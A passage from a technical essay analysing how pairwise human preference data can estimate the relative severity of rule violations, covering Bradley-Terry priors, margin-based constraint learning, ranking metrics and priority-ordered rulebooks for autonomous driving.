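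Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, repeated the exercise online in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. They used comparisons for 255 health states and equivalence questions for 28 of those. The comparisons worked well, with correlations between any two countries' scales ranging from 0.855 (the Netherlands and Italy) to 0.944 (Hungary and Italy).

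These correlations can't show whether the countries agree about ratios, because shifting or stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation. For example, the scores 1, 2 and 4 correlate perfectly with 11, 12 and 14. The four countries roughly agreed on the order of the conditions and the relative gaps between them, but one country could still have considered severe multiple sclerosis ten times as bad as some milder condition while another considered it only twice as bad. Only the equivalence questions could have shown whether the countries differed in this way.

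The number of people helped had less effect on respondents' choices than it should have. When the larger programme helped 10,000 people instead of 1,500, the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 points among the most educated. The severity of the illness also had too little effect. The equivalence questions had worked noticeably better in the 2010 study. Haagsma and colleagues concluded that questions in this form may not suit online surveys of the general public.

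They therefore took the missing zero and unit from the 2010 study's weights, by fitting a smooth curve between those weights and their own comparison results. The resulting weights ran from 0.004 for conditions such as mildly impaired distance vision to 0.677 for severe multiple sclerosis. Because the ratios between the new weights come from the old ones, the new weights can't independently confirm the old ones. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, likewise used paired comparisons from 3,994 people and placed the results on the 0-to-1 scale by regression.

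One can also build the anchors into the scale itself. One of the models in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* uses "being dead" and "full health" as fixed points and needs no equivalence question. For driving, one could add a drive without any violation to the list. But almost nobody would call a clean drive worse than one that brushes past a pedestrian, and near-unanimous votes give little information about how far apart the two drives are. The distance from zero would then be least certain for the gravest violations, unless people also compared the clean drive with violations so slight that some people barely minded them.

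## How much worse one violation is than another

Paired choices measure small differences in severity much better than large ones. If 60 of 100 people judge one violation worse than another, the Bradley-Terry model can estimate the difference in severity from the 60-40 split. If all 100 agree, their answers show which violation is worse but not by how much. This is a problem for safety because nearly everyone ranks the gravest violations as the worst.

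### When everyone agrees

Suppose all 100 annotators judge violation 2 worse than violation 1, and let $d = \beta(C_2 - C_1)$ be the gap between their costs in log-odds units. The likelihood of these votes, $\sigma(d)^{100}$, keeps rising with $d$, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains that the fitted chance of a dissenting answer is zero, which no finite costs can produce.

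The votes do set a lower bound. If each person agrees with probability $p$, all 100 agree with probability $p^{100}$, which falls below 5% when $p$ is less than about 0.970. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the gap is therefore

$$\log\frac{0.970}{0.030} \approx 3.5.$$

Unanimous answers set a lower bound on how much worse one violation is than another, but no upper bound. The lower bound rises slowly as more annotators are added. It is 1.4 with fourteen unanimous answers, as on some pairs in the driving study by Helou and colleagues, and 5.8 with a thousand.

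A few careless answers can change the estimate a lot. If one of the 100 people clicks the wrong video, the estimate drops from infinity to $\log 99$, or about 4.6. With three wrong clicks, it drops to about 3.5. If 2% of answers are mistakes regardless of the pair, agreement can't go much above 98%, so the estimated gap won't exceed about 3.9, no matter how serious the violation is.

### The prior decides

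A program still has to return a finite number, so researchers usually add a prior, which is an assumption about how bad each violation could plausibly be, made before seeing any human choices. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) assumes that an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This is the same as giving each item two imaginary comparisons with the average item, one won and one lost, and it guarantees a finite answer. *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) uses the same prior and points out that fitting without one amounts to assuming that every value on an infinite range is equally plausible, which puts almost all of the weight on enormous values.

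For two violations and 100 unanimous answers, this prior gives a gap of 4.8. With the same answers, a bell-curve prior on each cost gives a gap of 3.9 if its standard deviation is 1, 5.7 if it is 3, and 7.8 if it is 10.

Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, judged several priors by four criteria for rating sports teams, such as that swapping or removing teams should make no difference. The criteria don't single out one prior, because both a normal distribution and a generalised logistic distribution met all four. Each has one free parameter that controls its spread, and for a unanimous pair the spread determines the estimate of how much worse one violation is than the other.

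Regularisation, the penalty on large coefficients that Helou and colleagues used, works the same way. Penalising squared coefficients is equivalent to putting a bell-curve prior on them. Priors can still be useful, but a researcher who reports a gap of 4.8 should also report the lower bound of 3.5 and say how far the estimate moves when the prior changes.

### Chains of intermediate violations

The usual advice is to avoid unanimous pairs. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, recommend comparing items close enough that people sometimes confuse them. If the likely order is known in advance, they suggest comparing only neighbours in that order. Their examples come from image quality, but the arithmetic is the same for rule violations.

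Suppose the true gap between a mild violation and a grave one is 8. Only about one person in 3,000 would call the mild one worse, so 400 direct comparisons would most likely be unanimous, and we could conclude only that the gap is at least 4.9. If three other violations are spaced evenly between them, the same 400 comparisons can be split into 100 for each of the four adjacent pairs. The gap within each pair is 2, so about 88% of people agree on which violation is worse. The four estimated gaps add up to roughly 8, with a standard error of about 0.6.

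If the model holds, the link length that needs the fewest human choices for a given precision is about 2.4 units, where 92% of people agree. Shorter links require a longer chain, and each link adds its own error. With longer links, people again agree almost unanimously, so their choices give little information about how much worse one violation is.

Adding up the gaps along a chain relies on the Bradley-Terry model being right. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe a weaker property that many choice models share, called strong stochastic transitivity. If most people judge violation 2 worse than violation 1, and most judge 3 worse than 2, then the majority that judges 3 worse than 1 is at least as big as the larger of those two majorities. For majorities of 73% and 88%, this guarantees only 88%, whereas the Bradley-Terry model predicts 95%.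 Comparing the two ends of a long chain directly can't test the Bradley-Terry model, because that vote will be unanimous whether the true gap is 6 or 10. Small biases also accumulate. If each of the four links is overstated by 0.5, the total is off by 2, which is more than three times the standard error.

A chain works badly if its drives all break the same rule by increasing amounts, such as leaving a pedestrian 0.1 m too little room, then 0.2 m, then 0.3 m. Each drive dominates the next, so the answers will be nearly unanimous however small the steps. The links have to alternate between rules. For example, people could compare a small shortfall in clearance with a half-metre drift over the centre line, and that drift with a larger shortfall. Some violations may be impossible to connect this way, for instance if everyone judges hitting a person worse than anything else on the list.

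For very wide ranges, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk point to difference scaling instead. People see two pairs at once and say which pair differs more. This works even when the order within each pair is obvious, because people are comparing the sizes of the gaps.

### Putting strength of preference into the fit

Graded answers can also rescue a unanimous pair. Fang and colleagues place several models for such answers in the same family as Bradley-Terry. With "slightly worse" and "much worse" as possible answers, one can write

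$$P(\text{2 worse}) = \sigma(d), \qquad P(\text{2 much worse}) = \sigma(d - \kappa),$$

where $\kappa$ is the gap at which half of the answers are "much worse".

The answers determine $\kappa$. Suppose that on one pair 88% of people call violation 2 worse and 27% call it much worse. The log-odds are about 2 and −1, and $\kappa$ is the difference between them, 3. On another pair everyone calls violation 2 worse, which alone would give an infinite gap $d$. But 82% call it much worse, so $d - 3 \approx 1.5$ and $d$ is about 4.5.

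This assumes that "much worse" starts at the same gap for every person and every pair, which is doubtful. It also only moves the problem to larger gaps, because when everyone answers "much worse" for a pair, their answers still put no upper bound on the gap. A slider has the same problem at its end. The simplest model for numerical answers treats the slider's position as proportional to how much worse one trajectory is than the other, plus noise, but people can't report a difference larger than the slider's maximum.

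### Margins between groups of trajectories

Papadimitriou and Brown's method, PBICRL, adds strength of preference to constraint learning. Their first example is an agent crossing a three-by-three grid. One path is good, a second goes through an orange cell the agent should avoid, and a third goes through a red cell that is slightly worse. An expert compares every pair of paths, preferring the good path to both others and the orange path to the red one.

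They fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to these answers 100 times and averaged the results. The model missed the fact that the two bad paths are close together and far from the good one. The reason is visible in the likelihood. If $a$ is the gap between the good path and the orange one, and $b$ the gap between orange and red, the log-likelihood is

$$\log\sigma(a) + \log\sigma(b) + \log\sigma(a+b).$$

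Swapping $a$ and $b$ changes nothing, so the three answers can't show which gap is the larger.

Papadimitriou and Brown seem to go too far in concluding that the Bradley-Terry model fails to capture "how much more preferable" one option is. One expert answered each question once, so the data contained no disagreement from which the model could estimate the size of a gap. If 99 people in 100 had preferred the good path to the orange one, and 60 in 100 had preferred orange to red, the same model would have estimated the first gap to be about eleven times as large as the second.

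Their remedy is to subtract a margin $m$ inside the likelihood:

$$P(\tau_i \text{ preferred to } \tau_j) = \sigma\big(\beta(\bar R_i - \bar R_j) - m\big).$$

Here $\bar R$ is a trajectory's average reward per step after penalties. With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 log-odds units gives the observed preference a probability of only one half, so the fit pushes the two trajectories' rewards further apart. The formula has the same form as the one for "much worse", except that the researchers choose $m$ instead of estimating it from the answers. In the grid example, the expert said the gap between the good path and the orange one was about twice the gap between orange and red, and the researchers tuned the margins until the fitted rewards matched that ratio.

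The expert only has to sort trajectories into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and the researchers set one margin for each pair of groups. With 60 trajectories in each of three groups, this produces 10,800 comparisons from 180 group labels. The likelihood multiplies these comparisons as if they were independent, which they are not, so the method's estimates will look more certain than they should.

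The program then searches for penalties at random. Each feature of the environment has a penalty weight and a switch that sets whether the feature is a constraint. At each step the program picks a feature and either flips its switch or changes its weight by a small random amount. It keeps the change if the likelihood rises. If the likelihood falls, it keeps the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. At the end it returns the best-fitting combination. It doesn't train a new agent during the search, which saves a lot of time.

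### What the margins recovered

In the main test, a point moved across a plane towards a goal, and two regions of the plane were forbidden. The true penalty was 10 for the orange region and 100 for the red one. The program was given the rest of the reward, which was 1 for the distance feature and −1 for each step, and had to estimate the two penalties from the three groups of 60 trajectories.

With all margins at zero, PBICRL identified the two constraints and came fairly close to their weights, but it made the red penalty too small. The baseline, an earlier Bayesian method without the switches, wrongly penalized the distance and step features. The expert then stated that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. Tuning to that ratio gave margins of 0 between good and bad, 2.9 between bad and very bad, and 6.0 between good and very bad. Papadimitriou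 and Brown report that the inferred weights improved significantly, but they show the weights in a chart without printing the values.

The researchers calculated the "expert's" ratio of four from the groups' average rewards under the true penalties, rather than asking a person. The test therefore shows that the method can use a correct ratio, but not that anybody could supply one. The ratio is also hard to estimate, because although the true penalties differ by a factor of ten, the group averages also depend on how long each trajectory stays in a region. In a second test, with a robot arm and penalties of 20 and 100, the two gaps between groups were about equal, so someone who knew that red was five times as bad as orange could easily have given the wrong margin ratio.

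The ratio doesn't fix the absolute size of the penalties either. The search uses only the likelihood, with no term to keep the weights moderate. If some set of penalties separates the three groups completely, scaling those penalties up will eventually improve the fit further. The resulting sizes would then depend partly on where the search starts and how long it runs.

Two further tests used simulated running robots with a single forbidden zone. PBICRL located the zone's boundary with a mean squared error of 0.073 in one test and 0.20 in the other. The method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* had errors of 70 and 103 and took six to seven times as long. The comparison is uneven because PBICRL had 100 trajectories labelled as bad, while the other method had only demonstrations meant to be good. The errors also measure how accurately each method located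 the boundary, not how well it learned how bad crossing it is.

### Costs with a long tail

Li and colleagues criticize the Bradley-Terry model for a different reason. In their simulated tasks, most trajectories had low costs and a few had very high costs, but when they fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with safety labels, the learned costs were roughly symmetric. The learned distribution had a shorter right tail, and therefore a lower average cost.

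Their method, PbCRL, changes the part of the loss that deals with safe and unsafe labels. For a safe trajectory the loss is still $-\log\sigma(-C)$. For an unsafe one it becomes

$$-\log \sigma(C - \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the width of a "dead zone" above the safety threshold. The loss now pushes unsafe trajectories towards costs above $\delta$, when before it was enough to be above zero. This is another margin, placed between each unsafe trajectory and an imaginary one exactly on the threshold.

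Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the costs of unsafe trajectories. At any given cost, the new loss pushes the cost up harder than the old one does. If the costs under both losses start from the same value and are trained with the same learning rate, the dead-zone cost is therefore higher after every training step. As a result, a larger share of trajectories ends up above any given positive cost, which the paper calls a heavier right tail.

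The theorem does not show that the costs become correct, or even that their distribution gets the right shape. It treats each trajectory's cost as a free number and leaves out the comparisons between trajectories. In that setting, the costs keep rising slowly and never converge. After long training, the dead-zone cost exceeds the ordinary one by about $\delta$, whether the violation is slight or catastrophic. Because all the unsafe trajectories move up by about the same amount, the tail of the distribution doesn't stretch.

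It can still correct the average. In the earlier example, a model gave the worst of four trajectories a cost of 2 instead of 7, so the average was −0.25 instead of 1. Raising that cost by 2 makes the average 0.25, which gives the right verdict. Raising it by 5 makes the average exactly right, and raising it by 10 makes the average far too high. All of these versions rank the trajectories identically and give each one the correct safety label, so the designer can't use the labels to choose $\delta$.

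Li and colleagues used a dead zone with a width of 1 in the first stage of training. On a navigation task called Goal, the distance between the learned and true cost distributions was 38.9 without a dead zone, 33.5 with a width of 0.1, 16.8 with a width of 1, and 29.1 with a width of 2. The width therefore matters a lot, but choosing it this way requires the true costs, which a designer working with real people doesn't have. A second stage of training uses real labels to adjust the width until the model predicts the right share of unsafe trajectories, but this doesn't match how unsafe each one is. Another term in the loss favors spread-out cost estimates, which also changes their magnitudes for reasons unrelated to anybody's judgement of severity.

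### The benchmark results

The team tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, each with a limit on average cost. The "human" answers came from a program that knew the true costs. An agent trained with the dead zone stayed within the limit on all six, while one trained on ordinary Bradley-Terry costs exceeded it on five. The differences were largest on the three navigation tasks. In this table, accuracy is the share of comparisons that the cost model predicted correctly.

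| Task | Cost limit | True cost, dead zone | True cost, plain Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, dead zone | Accuracy, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 18.5 | 27.0 | 87% | 85% |
| Push | 35 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 86% | 84% |
| Button | 40 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 80% | 82% |

The dead-zone agents gave up some reward for this. Their average return was 23.4 on Goal, against 24.3 for the plain version, and 3.2 on Push, against 4.1. A third method, which learns a yes-or-no cost for each step, overestimated the danger. On Goal, its true cost was only 8.2, but its return was 5.8.

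In two simulated highway tasks, again only the dead-zone agents stayed within the limit. The explanation in terms of distributions fits less well here. On the blocked-road task, the learned costs were 5.9 away from the true distribution with the dead zone and 6.0 without it, so the dead zone must have helped in some other way, or the distance doesn't measure what matters. The team also trained a small language model on the human preferences from *Safe RLHF*. An AI judge preferred its answers to the starting model's for harmlessness 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the original method. This result involves real human choices, but there are no true costs to compare the learned ones with.

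The way the team simulated human answers may explain part of the symmetry they found. The program always picked the trajectory whose violations were less bad overall, so its answers contained none of the mistakes from which the Bradley-Terry model infers gaps. The shape of the learned distribution then has to come from the safety labels, the neural network and the moment when training stops. Papadimitriou and Brown's grid example has the same problem. In both papers the researchers added the gaps another way, using a ratio stated by an expert in one and a width chosen by the designer in the other.

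### Whether overestimating is the safer mistake

Li and colleagues defend pushing costs upwards because they consider underestimating risk the worse error. If the model underestimates the average cost, the agent behaves dangerously while it appears to satisfy the constraint, whereas an overestimate only makes the agent too cautious and reduces its reward. They also tried training the plain model with a stricter limit. This reduced the true cost on Goal, but they report a worse balance of reward and safety, and they point out that in practice nobody knows the true limit in numbers.

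This argument is reasonable when the agent can choose to be cautious. In a dilemma, neither direction of error is cautious, because overstating one violation means understating the other by comparison. If the car on the narrow road is penalized too heavily for passing close to a pedestrian, it will swing too readily into the oncoming lane, where it will eventually meet another car.

The dead zone in particular may not help much in dilemmas. If both trajectories are unsafe and both costs go up by about $\delta$, the difference between the costs stays the same, and so does the car's choice.

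### Why accuracy and rankings can't check the sizes

Researchers usually test a learned cost model by its accuracy on held-out choices. This accuracy depends only on which trajectory the model gives the higher cost. On Button, the plain Bradley-Terry model was slightly more accurate than the dead-zone model (82% against 80%, a difference within the uncertainty), but the agent trained on the Bradley-Terry model exceeded the cost limit by a quarter.

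Scoring the predicted probabilities is better, but it doesn't help much with large gaps. Suppose one model puts two violations 5 units apart and another puts them 10 apart, so they predict 99.3% and 99.995% agreement. A hundred new unanimous answers would favour the larger gap by only about two to one. If one of the hundred dissented, which could happen through a wrong click, the answers would instead favour the smaller gap by roughly 75 to one.

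Rank measures have the same blind spot by design. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's preferences with those implied by a reward function. With $P$ pairs on which they agree and $Q$ on which they disagree, it is

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

where $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count pairs that are tied for only the reward function or only the person. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If people rank three violations as mild, serious and grave, then costs of 1, 2 and 4 score a perfect 1, and so do costs of 1, 2 and 400.

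The measure is useful for its intended purpose. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when they hadn't. The group was small, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042).

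The team then turned a smooth version of the coefficient into a loss for learning rewards automatically. They prove that, with noise-free preferences and in the limit where the smooth version becomes exact, a reward function minimises this loss if and only if it reproduces every preference. The loss is therefore the same for all rewards that give the right order, whatever their magnitudes.

In an experiment in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the fitted weights depended heavily on the choice of loss. For timid driving, the usual Bradley-Terry loss gave a collision penalty of about 0.8, and the new loss gave about 2.4 from the same set of choices. Agents trained with the larger penalty collided less and attempted fewer overtakes. For fast driving, the two losses gave weights of about 0.5 and 7 for progress along the track. Muslimani and colleagues attribute this to choices that the model can't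 fit, which keep the weight low under the Bradley-Terry loss but have little effect under the new one. Reducing their effect may well be an advantage when the goal is a distinctive driving style, but it is no reason to treat 2.4 as the true badness of a collision.

A rank measure can detect wrong magnitudes if the options include risks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the coefficient, defines it for preferences between probability distributions over trajectories, and a single trajectory is the case with no uncertainty. Suppose people choose between a certain serious violation and a gamble with a 10% chance of the grave violation and a 90% chance of the mild one. If the penalties for the mild, serious and grave violations are 1, 2 and 4, the gamble's average penalty is 1.3, so it is the better option. If the grave violation's penalty is 400 instead, the average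 is about 41, and the certain violation is better. The two scales rank the options differently, so people's choices can be evidence against one of them. This test assumes that people judge a gamble by its average penalty. Someone who dislikes risk itself would make the grave violation look worse than she thinks it is.

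## Fixed exchange rates or strict priority among rules

People's choices between two rule-breaking trajectories might reflect either fixed exchange rates or a strict priority order among the rules. With fixed exchange rates, each rule has a weight, and enough mild violations always outweigh a grave one. If a grave violation has 400 times the weight of a mild one, for example, 401 mild violations outweigh it. Some people would object that no number of mild violations could. Their view fits a priority order, in which one violation of a higher-ranked rule is worse than any number of violations of the rules below it.

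Suppose pedestrian clearance has strict priority over lane keeping on the narrow road. The car will then cross the centre line by any distance to give the pedestrian one more centimetre of required clearance. If a metre of missing clearance is instead five times as bad as a metre over the line, that centimetre justifies moving at most 5 cm further over the line.

### How a rulebook compares two drives

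Engineers call a set of rules with priorities a *rulebook*. Censi and colleagues define one trajectory as at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less. Two rules may have equal rank, or the designer may leave their order open. If the rules are instead ranked one after another, with no ties or open orderings, trajectories are compared in *lexicographic* order, like words in a dictionary. A rule then matters only if both trajectories break every higher-ranked rule equally.

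In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle and has four possible trajectories. Trajectory a stops behind the obstacle and stays blocked. Trajectory b squeezes past within the lane but too close. Trajectories c and d keep their distance by crossing the lane boundary, and d takes the longer way round. Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between but not ranked against each other. This ranking makes trajectory a the worst and puts c ahead of d, but it doesn't settle whether b is better than c. From best to worst, the order is b, c, d, a if the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, and c, d, b, a if the designer ranks clearance above lane keeping. A human choice between b and c is evidence about which of these two rules should rank higher.

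### Weights that imitate a priority order

When each rule is simply kept or broken, ordinary weights can reproduce a strict order exactly. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it, and add up the weights of all the rules a drive breaks. In a chain of rules, the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each weight is larger than all the lower ones together, because

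$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{m-1} = 2^m - 1 < 2^m.$$

When violations are yes-or-no, a strict priority order can be written as a set of weights under which a drive that breaks only the top rule always gets a worse total than one that breaks every other rule. Yes-or-no violations therefore can't show whether people add up penalties or follow priorities. Not every set of weights gives a strict order, though. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, breaking the two lower rules totals 7, which is worse than the 5 for breaking the top one.

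This method ignores how badly a drive breaks each rule. Once the amounts count, a strict order would require

$$w_{ped} \, v_{ped} > w_{line} \, v_{line}$$

for every clearance shortfall above zero and every line violation. No finite weights can do this if the line violation can grow without limit, as it does when the score adds up over time. Even with a ratio of 1,000 between the weights, a one-centimetre shortfall loses to any line violation above 10. Putting a ceiling on the line score doesn't help if the clearance shortfall can be arbitrarily small.

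Finite weights can still reproduce a strict priority order if the scores have both a maximum and a smallest step. Suppose every rule is scored in whole centimetres up to 3 m, which gives 300 steps. Weights of 1, 301 and 301² per step then put three rules in strict order, just as place values do for the digits of a number. With 14 rules, the top weight would be about $10^{32}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so rounding would erase the contributions of the lowest rules.

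Replacing the weighted sum with a more complicated formula doesn't solve the problem when the scores are continuous. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) cites the well-known result that no single function can represent a strict priority between two real-valued criteria. If such a penalty function existed, then for each possible clearance shortfall, a drive that also goes a metre over the line would need a higher penalty than one that doesn't. Each shortfall would therefore have its own interval of penalties, and these intervals couldn't overlap because clearance takes priority. Every interval contains a fraction, but there are more possible shortfalls than fractions, so the function can't exist.

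A real study has finitely many pairs, so a large enough ratio of weights will always fit choices that follow a strict order. Such choices put a lower bound on the exchange rate, as unanimous votes did for the gap between two violations, but can't prove that the rate is infinite. It is easier to find evidence against a particular strict order, because one clear case in which people accept a violation of the higher rule to avoid violating the lower one contradicts it, unless the choice was a mistake.

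### Four models on the same drives

In the driving study, Helou and colleagues asked subject-matter experts to rank the study's 14 rules without seeing the votes. The experts' rulebook left 118 of the 1,682 pairs of drives undecided, mostly because the worst violations in the two drives were of rules that the experts hadn't ranked against each other. For those pairs, the team used a decision tree trained on the votes, which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the violation scores.

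The team also trained a logistic regression, which fits cost weights, and a random forest. It trained them on some traffic scenes and tested them on others. Chang and colleagues later added a hierarchical rulebook, which they designed independently of the dataset. It ranks groups of rules instead of single rules, since 19 rules allow more than $10^{35}$ possible orders. Safety-critical rules come first, followed by rules about keeping to the road, rules that make driving safer and smoother, rules that make the car predictable to others, and precautionary rules.

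| Model | Structure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rulebook with decision tree | Priority order, with gaps filled from data | 78.4% ± 2.8 |
| Logistic regression | Cost weights | 79.1% ± 2.5 |
| Hierarchical rulebook | Priority order among groups | 80.9% ± 1.8 |
| Random forest | Neither | 82.3% ± 2.4 |

All four error ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these figures which structure people use. The gap between the two rulebooks is also larger than the gap between either one and the regression. The rulebooks differ in their rules and violation scores as well as their rankings, so the details of a rulebook seem to matter at least as much here as the choice between priorities and weights.

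Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to human disagreement, since the median annotator matched the aggregate labels only about 84% of the time. A model could still exceed 84%, because it only has to predict the side the crowd favoured, which individual annotators often did not take.

Overall accuracy is also a weak test, because both structures give the same answer on most pairs. If they disagree on 10% of pairs and one of them is right on 60% of those, its overall accuracy is only two points higher, which is within the error ranges in the table. A better test would compare the structures only on the pairs where they disagree.

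A model with the wrong structure can predict an expert's choices almost as well as one with the right structure, as a simulation by Hüyük and colleagues shows. Their simulated expert compared courses of cancer treatment, giving top priority to keeping the patient's average white blood cell count above a threshold and second priority to shrinking the tumour. After training on 1,000 of the expert's choices, a model with two ranked criteria correctly predicted 92.4% (± 2.7) of new choices, and a model with a single reward function correctly predicted 89.1% (± 0.6).

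The two learned models predicted choices almost equally well but led to noticeably different treatment plans. The team trained a treatment program on each model and judged the resulting plans by the expert's true criteria. The plans from the two-level model were preferable to those from the single reward in about 69% of comparisons, though with an error range of 15 points.

The regression in the driving study also penalized large coefficients, which would make strict priorities harder to detect if people do use them, because a priority order needs extreme ratios between coefficients. A researcher testing for strict priority should relax the penalty and see whether the ratios keep growing.

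### A slight breach of a higher rule

Individual pairs can be more informative than the averages. In one pair, all 14 annotators preferred a slight drift onto the wrong side of the road to a very close pass of another vehicle. The experts' rulebook ranks the wrong-side rule higher, so under it the close pass was the better choice. Cost weights easily explain the votes, because a small amount of a serious violation can have a lower weighted cost than a large amount of a milder one.

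Helou and colleagues take the case as a sign that a strict order may be too rigid. It does count against the experts' ranking, but the annotators could also have followed a different strict order, with vehicle clearance above staying on the correct side. A second pair of trajectories could rule this out by comparing the same close pass with a long drive down the oncoming lane. If people then prefer the close pass, no strict order of the two rules fits both choices, so how much each rule is broken must matter.

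### When the model would rather hit the pedestrian

In the pair with two collisions, the random forest, like the logistic regression, wrongly rated hitting the pedestrian as better than hitting the vehicle. The expert rulebook agreed with most of the annotators. The case shows how badly a program can misjudge the severity of a grave violation that is rare in its training data.

Doing better would barely raise the program's accuracy. Suppose pedestrian collisions decide 20 of the 1,682 pairs. A model that gets all 20 wrong loses only 1.2 percentage points, less than the uncertainty on any figure in the table. A random forest has the same weakness, because a test that helps with only 20 pairs will seldom be the most useful one to add to a tree.

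A priority order avoids this mistake without any data on pedestrian collisions, because experts set the order. Helou and colleagues argue that the rulebook is better in this respect than even the random forest, although the rulebook is less accurate. That seems right for a car that will share the road with people. However, strict priority isn't necessary to avoid the mistake. One could also keep the weights and require that a unit of impact with a pedestrian always carry a larger penalty than the same impact with a vehicle.

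### Priorities that change with the scene

People may rank the rules differently in different situations. Chang and colleagues suggest that for an ambulance on duty, making progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. If a car's brakes are failing, precautionary rules and clearance become more important. These examples come from the designers, but the team also looked for changes of priority in the votes.

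It kept the safety-critical rules at the top and searched for the best order of the other groups in each of the 92 scenes. The search starts from the default order, repeatedly makes the swap between two groups that most improves agreement with the votes, and stops when no swap helps. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 85.1% when only neighbouring groups could be swapped, and to 86.0% when any two could.

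These gains are probably overstated. The team used the same separate training and test scenes as the earlier study for the rule thresholds, but it describes no such separation for the scene-specific priorities. The program seems to have selected each order to fit the same pairs it was then tested on. A scene has about 18 pairs, so a gain of five percentage points means roughly one more correct pair per scene, and picking the best of 24 possible orders could produce some of that gain by luck.

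Fixed exchange rates could produce the same pattern. Suppose people consider a metre of missing clearance five times as bad as a metre over the line. In one scene, one trajectory leaves 0.5 m too little clearance and the other goes 1 m over the line, and people call the missing clearance worse. In another scene, the missing clearance is only 0.1 m, and they call the line violation worse. A program that can only rank rules will treat this as a change in priorities, although the exchange rate was 5 in both scenes.

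Neither weights nor rankings explain every change in the annotators' preferences between scenes, because it also matters who caused the violation. In the scene where pedestrians walked up close to the car, the program matched the annotators' preference for holding course by ranking predictability above clearance. This solution is crude because the same ranking also permits the car to drive towards the pedestrians. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the car causes from those that others cause.

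Censi and colleagues had already done this for collisions. Their rulebook contains one rule against collisions for which the car is at fault and a lower-ranked rule against collisions that others cause. A car that must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle stays in its lane, because it would be at fault for hitting the vehicle. In a simulation with approaching vehicles, the planned path changed when the two kinds of collision were ranked differently instead of equally. The same split would work with cost weights. With either method, the designer has to decide who caused a violation before scoring it, which can be harder than measuring a distance.

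### Which rule decides depends on the score

Under a strict order, a single rule decides each comparison, so an engineer can explain a choice by naming that rule. Chang and colleagues tested how much this explanation depends on how they score violations. They changed one scoring method at a time and counted how often the preferred drive changed and how often a different rule decided the pair.

| Change in scoring | Accuracy | Preferred drive changed | Deciding rule changed |
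|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Add up clearance shortfalls instead of taking the worst | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Sort nearby vehicles by the car's heading, not its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Check only the car's centre point for the wrong side | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The second change affects whether a nearby vehicle counts as in front of the car or to its left or right. It altered only 23 preferences but changed the deciding rule in 251 pairs, about 15% of the dataset. A company that defends a manoeuvre by naming the deciding rule might therefore have chosen the same manoeuvre but named a different rule under an equally sensible definition.

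The last change works like a tolerance, because the car can put almost half its width on the wrong side before it counts as a violation. Accuracy fell by about two points, which is weak evidence that people mind smaller incursions, even though all 14 annotators chose a slight one over a very close pass.

The thresholds inside the rules also affect the result. Chang and colleagues adjusted them in order, starting with the highest-ranked rule, because the higher rules decide more of the comparisons. Accuracy on separate test scenes rose from 80.9% to 81.8%, a gain well within the error range.

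### Ignoring small differences

Helou and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps the ranking but ignores a violation of a higher rule if it falls below a threshold learned from data. The slight drift onto the wrong side would then count as zero, and the close pass would decide the comparison. The drawback is a jump at the threshold. If the threshold is 20 cm, a violation of 19 cm is ignored, while one of 21 cm outweighs any violation of the lower rules.

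One can instead apply the threshold to the difference between two drives, so that the next rule decides whenever they are close enough on the first. This can lead to circular preferences. Suppose clearance ranks first, differences of up to 20 cm don't count, and the three available drives are these:

| Drive | Missing clearance | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 m | 0 m |
| Q | 0.15 m | 1 m |
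| R | 0 m | 2 m |

P and Q are close enough on clearance that P wins on the line rule. Q beats R for the same reason. But P and R differ by 30 cm, so R beats P on clearance. Each drive loses to another, so none is best. Hüyük and colleagues use a similar cycle to show that a single reward function can't represent such preferences. Cycles like this in people's votes would suggest that they rank rules and ignore small differences.

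Their method learns the thresholds and the ranking together. Let $d_i$ be the difference in cost between trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ on criterion $i$. The probability that $\tau_1$ looks significantly worse on that criterion is

$$P_i(\text{worse}) = \sigma\big(\beta_i(d_i - \varepsilon_i)\big),$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the threshold. The probability that it looks significantly better is $\sigma(\beta_i(-d_i - \varepsilon_i))$, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie. With two ranked criteria,

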